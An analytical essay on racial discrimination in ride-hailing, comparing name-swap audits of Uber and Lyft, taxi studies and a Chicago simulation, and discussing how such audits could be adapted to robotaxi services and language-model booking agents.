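Accounts of this result differ on its size. In the working paper's abstract, drivers cancelled on these men more than three times as often as on white-named men, and in its conclusion, more than four times as often. NBER, which issued the paper, gives "nearly four times" in its summary, *Potential Biases of Ride-Sharing Drivers* (2017), and Ge and colleagues give "nearly five times" in their entry in a public trial registry. Kubota (2016), in *Researchers find ride-share drivers discriminate based on race and gender*, gives about 15 per cent as the cancellation rate. The confusion probably comes from mixing up the rate with the increase. White-named men faced a cancellation rate of 4.5 per cent overall. A rate of 15.7 per cent would be three and a half times that, while an increase of 15.7 percentage points gives a rate of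 about 20 per cent, or four and a half times.

### Why Lyft showed no cancellation gap

Lyft drivers cancelled slightly less often on the Black names. Ge and colleagues attribute this to when each app showed drivers the name. An UberX driver saw it only after accepting, so a driver who objected to it had to cancel, which the student could record. A Lyft driver saw the name with the request and could let it go to another driver, in which case the student might notice only a few more seconds of waiting for someone to accept.

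The Lyft figures are a useful check on the UberX result. If something other than the names, such as a lack of past trips, had put drivers off the Black-named accounts, Lyft drivers should also have cancelled on them more often.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that Lyft drivers discriminated through hidden refusals. Such refusals would not change the cancellation rates, so any sign of them would have to come from acceptance times. In Boston, Lyft acceptance times were practically identical for the two sets of names. The researchers mention longer times for men with Black names in some versions of the analysis, but with large errors. The remaining evidence is a four-second gap in Seattle, which slow screenshots could explain.

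A later experiment, reported in *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* (Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024), complicates the explanation further. The researchers worked with Uber to change what drivers saw on their screens, and one group saw the passenger's name before accepting, much as Lyft drivers did. If seeing names early leads drivers to decline requests they would otherwise have accepted and then cancelled, cancellations in this group should have fallen, but the researchers found little evidence of any change. Perhaps drivers with a few seconds to respond don't read the name until they have accepted. If so, Lyft's drivers may have differed from Uber's in some way other than what they saw.

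### Waits, and what the sample could detect

The extra cancellations in Boston did not lead to measurably longer waits. Among completed UberX trips, students using Black names waited 211 seconds on average after a driver accepted, compared with 226 seconds for white names. Ge and colleagues suggest that Boston had enough drivers nearby to replace the ones who cancelled.

A simpler part of the explanation is that the researchers' regressions on waiting time left out the 46 trips in which a driver had already cancelled. Those are the trips in which discrimination would have lengthened the wait. The simple averages above do include them, but an average barely changes when only a few passengers face serious delays. If each cancellation delayed a passenger by five minutes, five extra cancellations in every hundred requests would add only 15 seconds to the average, or about 6 per cent of the time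 from request to pickup.

The study was too small to find an effect like that. Using the Seattle data, the researchers calculated that they would need 1,736 observations for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent difference in waits, 434 for a 10 per cent difference and 193 for 15 per cent. They aimed for 1,000 requests in total, but the regressions included only 349 UberX trips and 364 Lyft trips. Even the calculated sample sizes look optimistic, because with the standard error they obtained on UberX waits, 0.073, they had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least 27 per cent.

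They made no such calculation for cancellations because the Seattle experiment had given them no reliable rate to start from. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a difference between cancellation rates of 10.1 and 4.9 per cent with 80 per cent power takes 402 requests under each kind of name. The Boston experiment had about 225 of each on UberX, which gives a power of roughly 55 per cent. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate the effect, because only their larger estimates are significant, so the true gap in Boston could well have been smaller than five points.

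The same arithmetic casts doubt on the researchers' account of Seattle. They thought UberX drivers there were accepting requests, seeing the passenger's name and cancelling, which passed the request to a driver further away. If each cancellation added five minutes, a 76-second gap in average waits would require about 25 extra cancellations per hundred requests, five times the excess in Boston. Seattle's drivers may have cancelled that often, but the testers did not log cancellations consistently enough to check.

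Payment problems ended the Boston experiment early. The invented passengers had no credit cards, so the researchers first paid with university cards, but the run of charges set off fraud warnings at the banks, Uber and Lyft. They then used the students' own cards, and later PayPal accounts in the false names, until Uber closed the accounts. The experiment fell only 89 requests short of the planned 1,000, so its lack of statistical power was mostly due to the plan itself. Still, a company can unintentionally stop a name-swap test by enforcing its ordinary fraud rules.

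### Longer rides for women

Women in Boston travelled about 5 per cent farther than men between the same points. Some described talkative drivers who took very long routes, in some cases through the same intersection several times. Others had drivers who started the meter before picking them up or left it running after dropping them off. Ge and colleagues attributed the extra distance to a mixture of profiteering and flirting.

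This is the least secure of the main findings. Nobody can assign a student's sex at random, so the result compares four women with four men. On Lyft the difference was about as large but not statistically significant. In Seattle, women's UberX trips covered about 6 per cent less distance than men's, but this difference was only marginally significant.

### The 2016 and 2020 versions

The working paper contains several errors. The Seattle total of 581 trips matches the breakdown by race and sex, but the counts for UberX, Lyft and Flywheel (208, 222 and 143) add up to 573. For Boston, the text gives 460 Lyft and 451 UberX requests in one place and reverses the two numbers in another. The regression tables support the first version. One table gives Flywheel's average acceptance time as 35 seconds for Black testers, 35 seconds for white testers and 44 seconds for everyone. None of these errors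 affects the cancellation result.

The timing of the registry entry matters more, because Ge and colleagues registered the trial in October 2016, seven months after the last ride. They listed five main outcomes: acceptance time, waiting time, cancellations, distance and driving time. The UberX cancellation gap has a p-value of about 0.04, which the simplest correction for five outcomes would raise to about 0.19. But they had redesigned the Boston experiment specifically to count cancellations, so it is fair to treat cancellations as the main outcome there, though the case for doing so would be stronger if they had registered that outcome before the rides began.

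The version published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2020), *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, drops the word "gender" from its title. Its abstract covers only Boston: UberX cancellations doubled, Lyft cancellations did not change, and waits on Uber were not measurably longer. The abstract does not mention low-density areas or women's longer rides. Anyone citing the 35 per cent longer waits or the street hails is therefore relying on the 2016 working paper.

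The best reason to believe the cancellation gap is real is that other researchers have found it too, including in larger samples. In the audit by Mejia and Parker mentioned earlier, drivers cancelled on 8 per cent of riders from minority groups and 3 per cent of white riders, according to JBHE's *University Study Finding Persisting Racial Bias by Ridesharing Drivers*. Knittel and colleagues' experiment at Uber covered 10,800 drivers in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle in late 2018, according to its registry entry, Knittel's *Using information to curb racial discrimination* (2024). Among drivers whose screens stayed the same, cancellations rose with the likelihood that a passenger's name belonged to a Black person. The passengers were real and used their own names, so the comparison lacks the random assignment of the Boston study. Two of the investigators also worked for Uber, though the company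 had no obvious reason to invent this result.

### What the researchers recommended

Ge and colleagues suggested replacing names with numbers, but they also suggested the opposite approach, in which Uber would show names at once, as Lyft does, on the grounds that a refusal delays the passenger by seconds and a cancellation by minutes. Some drivers would still discriminate, but the change is meant to reduce the delay for the passengers they reject. It would also make discrimination much harder to measure from outside.

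They also proposed regular audits, analysis of the companies' own trip records, and heavier penalties for cancelling, including for drivers who accept a trip but never arrive. Fixed fares would remove drivers' incentive to take women on longer routes, and Uber had already begun to introduce them. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that both companies responded to the study by saying they did not tolerate discrimination.

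The researchers worried that some of these remedies would relocate the discrimination. In The Conversation's *How ride-hailing apps like Uber continue cab industry's history of racial discrimination*, they warned that drivers who could no longer cancel might give Black passengers low ratings or avoid their neighbourhoods. Low ratings could be worse than cancellations, since every later driver sees them. Kubota reported that Zoepf compared the problem to stepping on a carpet and watching "bubbles pop up over here". Black and white testers received similar star ratings in both cities, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the drivers most likely to leave a bad rating may have been the ones who cancelled and never met the passenger.

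The most successful remedy so far was to show drivers the passenger's star rating in larger type. When Knittel and colleagues had Uber do this for another group of drivers in the 2018 experiment, the racial gap in cancellations disappeared. That result fits statistical discrimination better than prejudice.

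## Whether ride-hail apps reduced the discrimination found in taxis

Knowing whether ride-hail apps left Black passengers better or worse off requires comparing the cancellation gap on UberX in Boston with how taxi drivers treated them. The move from taxis to apps raised the same question that driverless cars raise now. Drivers using the apps could no longer refuse passengers by driving past them, but they had other ways to refuse. Because taxis and apps operated in the same cities at the same time, researchers could test both together.

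### Taxi tests before the apps

Much of the early evidence on taxi discrimination comes from Washington, DC, including an audit that Ridley, Bayton and Outtz published in 1989 (cited in Brown's *Ridehail Revolution*, 2018). *Equity Effects of Rare Events on Transportation Network Company and Transit Riders* (Nock, Harper and colleagues, 2023) reports that in audits since the 1980s, Black passengers waited between 27 and 52 per cent longer for a taxi than white passengers. The 52 per cent figure is Brown's result from Los Angeles.

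The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, and one of its predecessors investigated Washington's taxis in 1993 and 1999. They found discrimination against Black people in 36 per cent of street hails. A press release from the Equal Rights Center (2011) dates the same figure to 2003, probably the year the group published it. The gap between Black and white testers may be smaller than 36 percentage points, because rates from paired tests often count every pair in which the Black tester did worse, without subtracting the pairs in which the white tester did worse.

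The same investigations found that pickup requests succeeded 14 times more often in white neighbourhoods than in Black ones. If that is a ratio of success rates, at most about 7 per cent of requests from Black neighbourhoods succeeded. Taxi discrimination therefore depended on where passengers were as well as who they were. In *Mitchell v. DCX, Inc.* (2003), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, two people and the Equal Rights Center alleged that Diamond Cab had not sent them taxis because they were calling from the mostly Black Southeast quadrant.

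Drivers were still refusing passengers when the apps arrived. Over Labor Day weekend in 2014, undercover riders in Washington, DC, tested 63 vehicles and wrote ten tickets for refusing to carry someone, according to the DC Taxicab Commission's *DCTaxicab Commission Announces Results of Anonymous Riders Program* (2014). Determining how many of the ten refusals had to do with race would require comparing how drivers treated riders of different races.

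### The reasons drivers gave

Taxi drivers' representatives talked mostly about safety. In November 1999 Nathan Price, president of Washington's Professional Taxicab Association, told The Common Denominator that the police chief had promised him more patrols in high-crime neighbourhoods. Price also said that denying service to African-Americans had to end. Brown points out that if each driver avoids an area he thinks is dangerous, together they may leave it with almost no taxis, even without coordinating.

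Fear of crime is also the most respectable reason a driver can give, so drivers' own accounts of it are weak evidence. Their behaviour is more informative. *The Supply Side of Discrimination*, a study of where Boston taxi drivers chose to work, attributes most of their avoidance of Black and Asian residents to statistical discrimination. Drivers avoided some neighbourhoods because they were unsure what they would earn there. They did this less as they gained experience and could predict their earnings better, which is hard to explain if dislike was the main cause.

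An app can address some of these worries. It charges the passenger's card automatically, keeps a record of who was in the car, and shows the driver the passenger's rating from earlier trips. It can also send a driver to a passenger in a district where he would never have cruised for one. Uber and Lyft also pressured drivers to accept requests. Brown describes bonuses for high acceptance rates and "time outs" of two to 30 minutes, during which a driver who had cancelled several trips in a row got no requests.

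### Taxis and apps side by side in Los Angeles

Brown, then a doctoral student at UCLA, tested Uber, Lyft and taxis in a single audit, which she describes in *The Equalizer* in Transfers Magazine. Between October and December 2017, 18 students requested more than 1,700 trips at all hours from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. The students were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, between 20 and 30 years old, plainly dressed, and rated at least 4.5 stars on the apps.

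The students travelled between two fixed sites about two miles apart. One was in the centre of Culver City, where most residents are white. The other was on the border between a mostly Black and a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood, where the median income was about half as high. A driver who feared the second site should have refused every student who called from it, so that fear could not explain differences between students at the same site. This design cannot measure how whole districts are treated.

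| Outcome | Taxis | Uber and Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, all riders | 24.3 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Extra wait for Black riders, compared with white riders | 10 min 30 s | 52 s (Uber), 1 min 4 s (Lyft) |
| Extra cancellations for Black riders, compared with white riders | 11 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Requests that never led to a ride | nearly 20% | 0.3% (4 of 1,271) |

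Asian and Hispanic riders' waits and cancellations did not differ significantly from white riders'. The results also did not vary with the driver's apparent race, sex or age.

Taxis cancelled on about 15 per cent of white riders and just over 25 per cent of Black riders, a difference of 11 points. Next City reported this as 73 per cent, which is the increase relative to the rate for white riders (11 is 73 per cent of 15) but is easy to misread as a cancellation rate.

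Black riders' extra wait was nine and a half minutes shorter with the apps than with taxis, mostly because the apps were four times as fast for everyone. Had the extra wait stayed at 43 per cent of the average wait, as it was with taxis, it would still have fallen to about two and a half minutes. The apps also treated people more equally, since the extra wait was only 15 to 19 per cent of the average app wait.

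With 18 students in four racial groups, the results for Black riders depend on a few people. There were also only about 430 taxi bookings, and if the four groups made equal numbers of them, the 11-point taxi gap has a confidence interval from about zero to 22 points. The comparison between services is more reliable than this suggests, because the same students used all of them. If one of the Black students was slow to come to the kerb, he was presumably slow for Uber drivers too, so his slowness could not explain why the gap was so much larger for taxis.

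Brown's students booked taxis by phone, so her results are a poor guide to street hails. A dispatcher hears a voice and perhaps a name, and the driver sees the passenger only on arrival. For many passengers, the important difference was that the apps found another driver after a cancellation, while a cancelled taxi usually meant no ride. Brown writes that riders reached their destinations in 99.7 per cent of cancelled Uber and Lyft trips, but that figure corresponds to four failures among all 1,271 requests. The failure rate for cancelled trips must have been somewhat higher, though still far below the rate for taxis.

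### Where Lyft's cars went

Brown obtained records of every Lyft trip in Los Angeles County from September to November 2016, more than 6.3 million in all, to see whether drivers avoided whole districts. The trips reached census tracts holding 99.8 per cent of the county's population. After she adjusted for factors such as density, income and car ownership, riders in majority-Black neighbourhoods took about 17 per cent more trips each than riders in neighbourhoods with no racial majority. Riders in majority-Asian neighbourhoods took about 14 per cent fewer, and those in majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods about 4 per cent fewer.

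These figures make it very unlikely that Lyft drivers boycotted Black districts. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the service, because a tract can count as reached with very few trips, and a record of completed rides omits people who gave up after a long wait. Heavy use can also reflect need, since the strongest predictor of how often people took Lyft was the share of nearby households without a car.

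Brown had no matching taxi records for Los Angeles, so she could compare Lyft only with taxis' general history of avoiding these areas. New York offers a more direct comparison. She cites figures from the transport analyst Bruce Schaller showing that between June 2013 and June 2016, ride-hail added 670,000 trips in Manhattan and more than two million in the other boroughs and northern Manhattan, where yellow cabs were scarcer.

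### Whether hiding riders' details moved the bias

After the first reports of discrimination on the apps, companies removed details that indicated race and sex from the request drivers saw, so drivers would learn who the passenger was only after accepting. Chris Parker of American University told NBC Philadelphia that the hope was that the bias would stop, but he and his colleague Jorge Mejia suspected some drivers would still find a way to avoid certain passengers.

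*When Transparency Fails* describes an experiment run in Washington, DC, from early October to mid-November 2018, according to *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020). The researchers varied the names and profile pictures on rider accounts, and some accounts signalled support for LGBT rights. They found no bias in whether drivers accepted a request. After accepting, drivers cancelled more often on riders from minority groups and on riders who seemed to support LGBT rights. The cancellation rate for minority riders was more than double that for white riders, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The rider's sex made no detectable difference.

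The experiment cannot establish whether hiding the details moved discrimination from the request to the cancellation, because it took place entirely after the change. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The Boston results fit the idea, since the cancellation gap appeared only on UberX, where drivers saw names only after accepting. But Lyft drivers in Los Angeles saw the name and a photo before accepting, and they still cancelled more often on Black riders. The best test of the three is the randomised experiment inside Uber's app, in which Knittel and colleagues found little evidence that showing names earlier raised or lowered cancellations.

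Some drivers probably cancelled on Black passengers whether the app showed passenger details before or after the driver accepted the ride. Hiding the details until acceptance kept drivers from using them to decline earlier, but it is unclear how many drivers who would have declined cancelled instead. Even if many did, the bias would have moved within the matching channel, which includes both declining and cancelling.

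Mejia and Parker also compared busy and quiet times. Discrimination could rise at busy times because drivers with plenty of requests can be choosier, or fall because higher fares mean drivers lose more money by refusing a ride. They found that cancellations on minority riders fell at peak times, but cancellations on riders who signalled LGBT support did not. The racial result suggests that higher fares change some drivers' decisions, but it doesn't show why those drivers would otherwise cancel. A higher fare might outweigh a driver's dislike of a passenger, or compensate him for a trip he expects to be less profitable.

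### Simulating Chicago

Audits found that drivers cancelled up to twice as often on Black riders, yet in Boston those riders did not wait measurably longer. To explain this, Cobb, Mohan and colleagues simulated ride-hailing in Chicago, a heavily segregated city that publishes a record of every trip (*Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*, 2024). Nock and colleagues' report on a preliminary version of the model explains how it works.

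The simulation starts with a day of real trips. The city rounds the times to 15 minutes and gives many locations only by community area, so the model assigns an exact minute and intersection at random. The records don't include the rider's race, so the model uses the time of day to estimate whether the trip began or ended at the rider's home, then draws a race at random based on that area's racial make-up. If neither end seems to be home, it uses the citywide make-up.

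The model adds drivers at random intersections when too many riders are unmatched. Drivers travel at 22 miles an hour and leave once they have earned enough. A driver with no passenger heads for the nearest of the five busiest areas at that hour. Every eight seconds, the model matches free drivers with riders within five kilometres, or within ten if nobody is closer, taking into account distance, how long the rider has waited and how much the driver has earned.

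The researchers then made some of the simulated drivers refuse every Black rider. Nobody else in the simulation cancels, so they raised the share of these drivers until the cancellation rate for Black riders matched the Boston gap of about five percentage points. This took 3.3 per cent of drivers in the preliminary version of the paper and more than 3 per cent in Cobb and colleagues' final estimate.

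Biased drivers can cause cancellations on 5 per cent of requests while making up only 3.3 per cent of all drivers, because they are free again eight seconds after refusing a rider, whereas an ordinary driver who gets a match is busy until the trip ends. To produce that many refusals, biased drivers would have to make up nearly 5 per cent of the free drivers Black riders are matched with. When Nock and colleagues had the same share of drivers refuse Hispanic riders as well, cancellations on Black riders rose to as much as 10 per cent. The researchers suspected that these drivers, with fewer people they were willing to carry, more often got stuck in neighbourhoods where they refused to pick anyone up.

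The 3 per cent is a minimum because it holds only if biased drivers refuse Black riders every time. If they refused only half the time, there would have to be roughly twice as many of them.

### Why the cancellations barely lengthen the average wait

When Cobb and colleagues included biased drivers, they found that discrimination added less than a minute to the average difference in waits, about a tenth of the difference found with taxis. In the preliminary runs, it added only two or three seconds to Black riders' waits. A refused rider goes back into the pool, gets priority for having waited longer, and usually has another driver within seconds. But someone passed by a taxi must wait for the next empty one, and that driver may also pass them by.

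Several of the model's assumptions make it underestimate how much refusals delay riders. Simulated drivers refuse at once, whereas some drivers in Boston accepted a ride and then sat still or drove the other way. The preliminary model also had plenty of spare drivers. When the researchers varied the number, the overall racial gap in waiting times was 9 per cent with the fewest spare drivers and 6 per cent with the most. A refusal late on a wet night could delay a rider far more than a whole-day average suggests.

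The main result holds despite these objections. By the same calculation used for Boston, five extra cancellations per hundred requests would add only one minute to the average wait, even if each delayed the passenger by 20 minutes. However, that average would understate the delay for the five passengers affected.

The same arithmetic makes Brown's Los Angeles figures harder to explain. Black riders in her study waited about a minute longer for Uber and Lyft but had only four more cancellations per hundred requests. Cancellations could account for the longer wait only if each one added 22 to 27 minutes, and the average wait was under six minutes. Lyft drivers could have declined Black riders' requests before accepting them, which would not count as a cancellation. Uber drivers saw only a rating before accepting, so the gap on Uber remains unexplained unless drivers took longer to reach Black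 riders or the few Black testers differed from the others in some way.

### Why segregation still leaves a gap

When Cobb and colleagues ran the simulation with no biased drivers, Black riders still waited about 50 per cent longer than white riders on average. Many of Chicago's Black residents live on the South Side, further from the busy downtown areas where drivers gather, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination*. Giving Black riders the same waits as white riders would save time worth an estimated $4.2 million to $7 million a year.

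The 50 per cent estimate is much less certain than the finding about cancellations. The city does not record waits, so the study's waits all come from a model and depend on its rule for where empty cars go. In the preliminary version, Nock and colleagues put the gap due to segregation at up to 15 per cent, and on one of the days they simulated, Black riders did not wait longer. They planned to add data on where drivers live, try other rules for where empty cars go, and test the effect of leaving out trips to O'Hare airport. Choices like these could change the result a great deal, and the estimate rose from at most 15 per cent to about 50 per cent between versions, so it should have a wide margin of error.

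The way the model assigns race probably has the opposite effect. Many riders are given a race drawn from the racial makeup of the whole city, and the method relies on the assumption that ride-hail users in an area resemble its residents. Random errors in assigning race mix the two groups together, which makes their waits look more alike than they are.

Some independent evidence supports the direction of the result. CNT's *Is Ridehailing Equitably Available Across Chicago?* used the waits that Uber's and Lyft's apps predicted over nine days in February 2019, which were shortest on the North Side and much longer on the Far South Side. CNT combined them with census data and estimated that Black and Hispanic residents would wait substantially longer at home than white residents, even among households above twice the poverty line. Predicted waits can be wrong, as a former head of Uber admitted,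 but these do not depend on Cobb and colleagues' model. Chicago may be an extreme case, since its gaps were the largest of the ten cities CNT analysed. Hughes and MacKenzie, whom Brown cites, found almost no difference in expected waits between low- and high-income neighbourhoods.

CNT also found that many drivers live on the South Side, so many must be leaving it to work. Most may be going where they can earn more, as the simulation assumes. Some may be avoiding Black neighbourhoods, and the simulation would count the resulting delays as an effect of segregation, because its biased drivers discriminate only by refusing a match. "No biased drivers" therefore means only that nobody cancels because of race, and race could still affect where drivers choose to wait. Whatever the drivers' reasons, low demand can sustain itself, because long waits discourage riders and fewer riders attract fewer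 drivers.

### Which result each study supports

| Evidence | What it compares | Result it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's audit | Phone-booked taxis and apps, with the same students and sites | Fallen: smaller gaps in cancellations and waits, though neither disappeared |
| Brown's Lyft records | Neighbourhoods on one app, with no taxi records | Fallen, but only if taxis served the same areas worse |
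| *When Transparency Fails* | Riders on one platform after it hid their details | Persisting: drivers still cancelled more on minority riders |
| Cobb and colleagues | Simulated waits with and without biased drivers | Fallen for delays caused by refusals, persisting for delays caused by where people live |

None of these studies looked for a gap in who could open an account, though the apps may have created one. Anyone with cash could hail a taxi, but an app requires a phone and a means of electronic payment. Brown cites Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation figures showing that 18.2 per cent of Black households and 16.2 per cent of Hispanic households had no bank account, compared with 3.1 per cent of white households. Some of these households could still have used Lyft, which accepted prepaid cards.

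Of the changes that came with the move from taxis to apps, automatic card payment is the most likely to have relocated discrimination. Nock and colleagues list it among the features that gave drivers less reason to judge passengers by their appearance, because drivers know they will be paid. If so, requiring a card helped Black passengers who had one get rides but shut out some of those who did not. Measuring this trade-off would require counting the people who used to hail taxis with cash and could not open an account. An audit cannot count them if all its testers have working accounts.

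## Which driver tests still work when there is no driver

The audits in Seattle, Boston, Los Angeles and Washington tested how drivers treated different passengers. Whether their methods work for a robotaxi depends on who makes the decision in each of the seven channels.

| Channel | Who decides in a taxi | Who decides in ride-hail | Who decides in a robotaxi service | Test that can find a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
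| Service area | Drivers, within the city's licence | Drivers, within the company's region | Company planners and regulators | Comparison of maps with census data |
| Account | Nobody, for a street hail | Company rules and reviewers | Company rules, identity software and reviewers | Matched applications |
| Matching | Driver or dispatcher | Software, then the driver | Software | Name swap, with every refusal logged |
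| Wait | Drivers, by where they cruise | Drivers, by where they wait and whom they cancel on | Software that positions empty cars | Timed requests from matched places |
| Ride | Driver | Driver, guided by the app | Driving software, vehicle designers and remote staff | Live testers, including disabled testers |
| Fare | City tariff, and the driver's route | Company pricing software | Company pricing software | Simultaneous price quotes |
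| Sanction | Driver, for that trip only | Drivers' ratings and company reviewers | Company reviewers, with camera footage | Matched incidents and appeals |

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) divides a trip into hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off. Testers who only take trips would miss three of the seven channels, because the service area and the account come before anyone can request a ride and the sanction comes after drop-off.

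An audit of ride-hail samples hundreds of drivers who each decide separately, and randomisation evens out the differences between them. In a robotaxi service, far fewer people make the decisions, and the company's planners set the service area once for everybody. If a Black tester and a white tester stand on the same corner outside that area, neither gets a car, and the pair counts as equal treatment. To find a gap there, a researcher has to compare places instead of people. Places differ in many ways besides the race of their residents, which is the kind of problem audits were meant to avoid.

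### Why a name swap will probably find nothing

No researcher appears to have published a paired audit of a robotaxi service by early December 2026. Repeating the Boston experiment, with Black-sounding and white-sounding names on otherwise similar accounts, would probably show no gap in refusals. On Uber's app, Waymo gives priority to requests close to a free car, which doesn't depend on the rider's name. The car shows the rider's initials on its roof, but only to help the rider find it.

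Software could still treat groups differently through pickup address, payment method or account history. A good name-swap test keeps these the same, so it cannot detect their effects.

A result of zero is still worth having, and it is possible to say how much it rules out. Suppose testers make 300 requests under Black-sounding names and get no refusals. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance falls to 5 per cent:

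$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The researcher can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the refusal rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of requests gives nearly the same answer. The gap against Black riders cannot be larger than the rate at which they are refused, so it is also below about one percentage point, however often the white-named accounts are refused. The gap on UberX in Boston was about five points. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 requests.

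The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, which is less likely to be true of software than of drivers. One driver's refusal is weak evidence of what the next driver will do. Software may apply the same rule to an account every time, in which case 300 requests from ten accounts amount to ten observations, and no refusals in ten gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the refusal rate. Using many accounts for a few trips each is better, although the Boston researchers' trouble with fraud checks suggests that this would be hard.

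The researcher must also decide what counts as a refusal when there is no driver. The app might report that no cars are available, or the car might stop across a busy road and leave before the rider reaches it. If testers record only cancellations, they will miss both.

A null result also needs evidence that the test could have found a gap. The simplest check is to run the same names, routes and hours on human-driven ride-hail in the same city. If drivers cancel more often on the Black names and the robotaxis refuse nobody, that is good evidence that the gap at matching has fallen. If the drivers show no gap either, the names may have been too weak a signal, or drivers in that city may not discriminate in this way. In either case, we learn little from the robotaxi result about what automation changed.

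Even a convincing null result applies only to the software version tested. A company can change the matching rule for its whole fleet with one update, whereas thousands of drivers are unlikely to change their habits overnight. Repeating a small test every few months would therefore be more useful than running a large one once.

### Where people still use their judgement

Remote support staff come closest to replacing the driver. According to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*, a guide to Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta, passengers have seven minutes to board. If someone has reached the car but needs more time to settle in, the car waits, and Waymo's support team may call to ask whether they need help. Waymo also uses cameras to check that the car is clean and that passengers follow the rules. The microphones are on only during support calls. Staff who look at the footage or take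 a call can form an impression of the passenger's race, much as a driver would.

Live testers could call staff with the same minor problem, such as a drop-off point on the wrong side of the road, and record how long staff took to answer and whether they fixed it. One tester fluent in both African American English and standard American English could make one call in each, which would keep the voice and manner similar. Staff who can see into the car would see the same face both times, so this version tests only the response to speech. Most trips presumably involve no call, so even a large gap in how staff respond would affect few riders, but some of them would be stranded or in trouble.

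Account reviewers decide the cases of people whom an automated check has rejected or the company has suspended. A paired test works well for these decisions because the researcher can submit two appeals that differ only in the name or photograph.

Planners make too few decisions for a paired test, so the evidence has to come from maps, ride records and, if a regulator or court can get them, the planners' written explanations of their choices.

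### Robotaxis and drivers on the same app

On some apps, one request can bring either a robotaxi or a human driver. In Austin and Atlanta, riders can book a Waymo only through Uber. According to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), anyone who requests UberX or one of three similar ride types may be offered a Waymo. It costs the same as a ride with a driver, and riders who decline or don't respond get a driver automatically.

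Uber has a similar arrangement with two other companies in Las Vegas. Zoox's cars joined the Uber app there on 16 November 2026 (Technopolis News, *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas*, 2026). Nevada has approved up to 1,000 robotaxis in the surrounding county under Uber's partnerships. By 2 December, Hyundai's Motional was also carrying Uber customers there without drivers (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). Riders cannot choose a Zoox, but a setting in the app raises their chances of getting one.

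These partnerships can end quickly. Waymo's cars disappeared from Uber's app in Phoenix after three years (Popa, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*, 2026). Waymo will launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, ending Uber's exclusive arrangement (Popa, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*, 2026). Uber plans to keep listing Waymo rides while the companies' agreement lasts. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, calls the uncertainty about which car will come "a little bit of a crapshoot" (EconoTimes, *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*, 2026).

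Because riders can decline a Waymo, a researcher can randomly assign the kind of vehicle. A tester in Austin could request an eligible ride and, whenever the app offered a Waymo, accept or decline it based on a coin tossed beforehand. The two sets of trips would then have, on average, the same streets, hours, accounts and prices, and differ only in the kind of vehicle. If half the accounts had Black-sounding names, the researcher could compare the racial gap among trips with drivers to the gap among trips without them. Comparing Waymo's riders with Uber's riders in general would be much less reliable, because the two groups may live in different places and have different reasons for choosing the service.

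The clock should start when the tester accepts or declines, so that time spent reading the offer does not count against the driver. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference between cancellation rates of 10 and 5 per cent takes 870 trips with drivers, so testers who accept or decline by tossing a fair coin would need 1,740 offers. If one request in five brought an offer, they would need to make 8,700 requests. Declining three offers in every four would reduce this to 5,800 but make the results for the robotaxis less precise.

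The experiment also wouldn't measure the effect of removing the driver in places where robotaxis seldom go. In Boston, Ge and colleagues found that the extra cancellations for men with Black names were concentrated in areas of low population density. If available robotaxis are mostly in dense districts, most offers will come there, where drivers may discriminate least. The measured benefit of removing the driver would then be smaller than the benefit to riders in outlying districts if robotaxis served those areas.

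### When the choice of vehicle is unequal

A mixed network can widen a gap even if the robotaxis treat everyone alike and the drivers behave no worse than before. In a hypothetical city, drivers cancel 10 per cent of Black riders' requests and 5 per cent of white riders'. Robotaxis that never cancel are then introduced, but they work mainly in white districts, so they take 40 per cent of white riders' requests and only 10 per cent of Black riders'. The overall cancellation rate falls from 10 to 9 per cent for Black riders and from 5 to 3 per cent for white riders, so the gap grows from five percentage points to six.

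Testing each kind of vehicle separately would miss this, because the robotaxis would show no gap and the drivers would show the same gap as before. A researcher therefore has to treat the offer of a robotaxi as a separate outcome and record how often riders in different places get one. An offer can also save the rider money, since the fare is the same and Waymo does not expect tips.

Some rules about who is offered a robotaxi are public. Uber's guide excludes teenagers' accounts, airport trips and several ride types, including shared rides, from Waymo matches in Austin and Atlanta. Shared rides are usually cheaper, so people who choose them to save money never get a robotaxi. But in Las Vegas, Uber's cheap Wait & Save rides are eligible for a Zoox. Whether the Austin rule burdens one racial group more than others depends on who books shared rides. Only Uber has the records to work that out.

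A difference in completed robotaxi trips could reflect riders' own choices. A Black rider who is tired of cancellations has a good reason to switch on the preference for autonomous cars, while others may distrust the technology and decline every offer. Robotaxi offers to test accounts with identical settings are therefore a better measure of what the company does.

Bias could also pass from human drivers to robotaxis on an app that offers both. Passengers' star ratings on such an app come from the human drivers. If the app used those ratings to decide who got a robotaxi, and some drivers gave Black passengers unfairly low ratings, those passengers would be less likely to get one. A name-swap test with new accounts would not detect this, because new accounts have no ratings. Detecting it would require accounts with a history of real trips, or the company's own data.

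### Service agents built on language models

A company can also use a language model to take ride bookings or answer complaints. The old tests apply directly to these conversations. An auditor can send the same message twice, changing only the name, and repeat this thousands of times at little cost and without taking up a driver's time.

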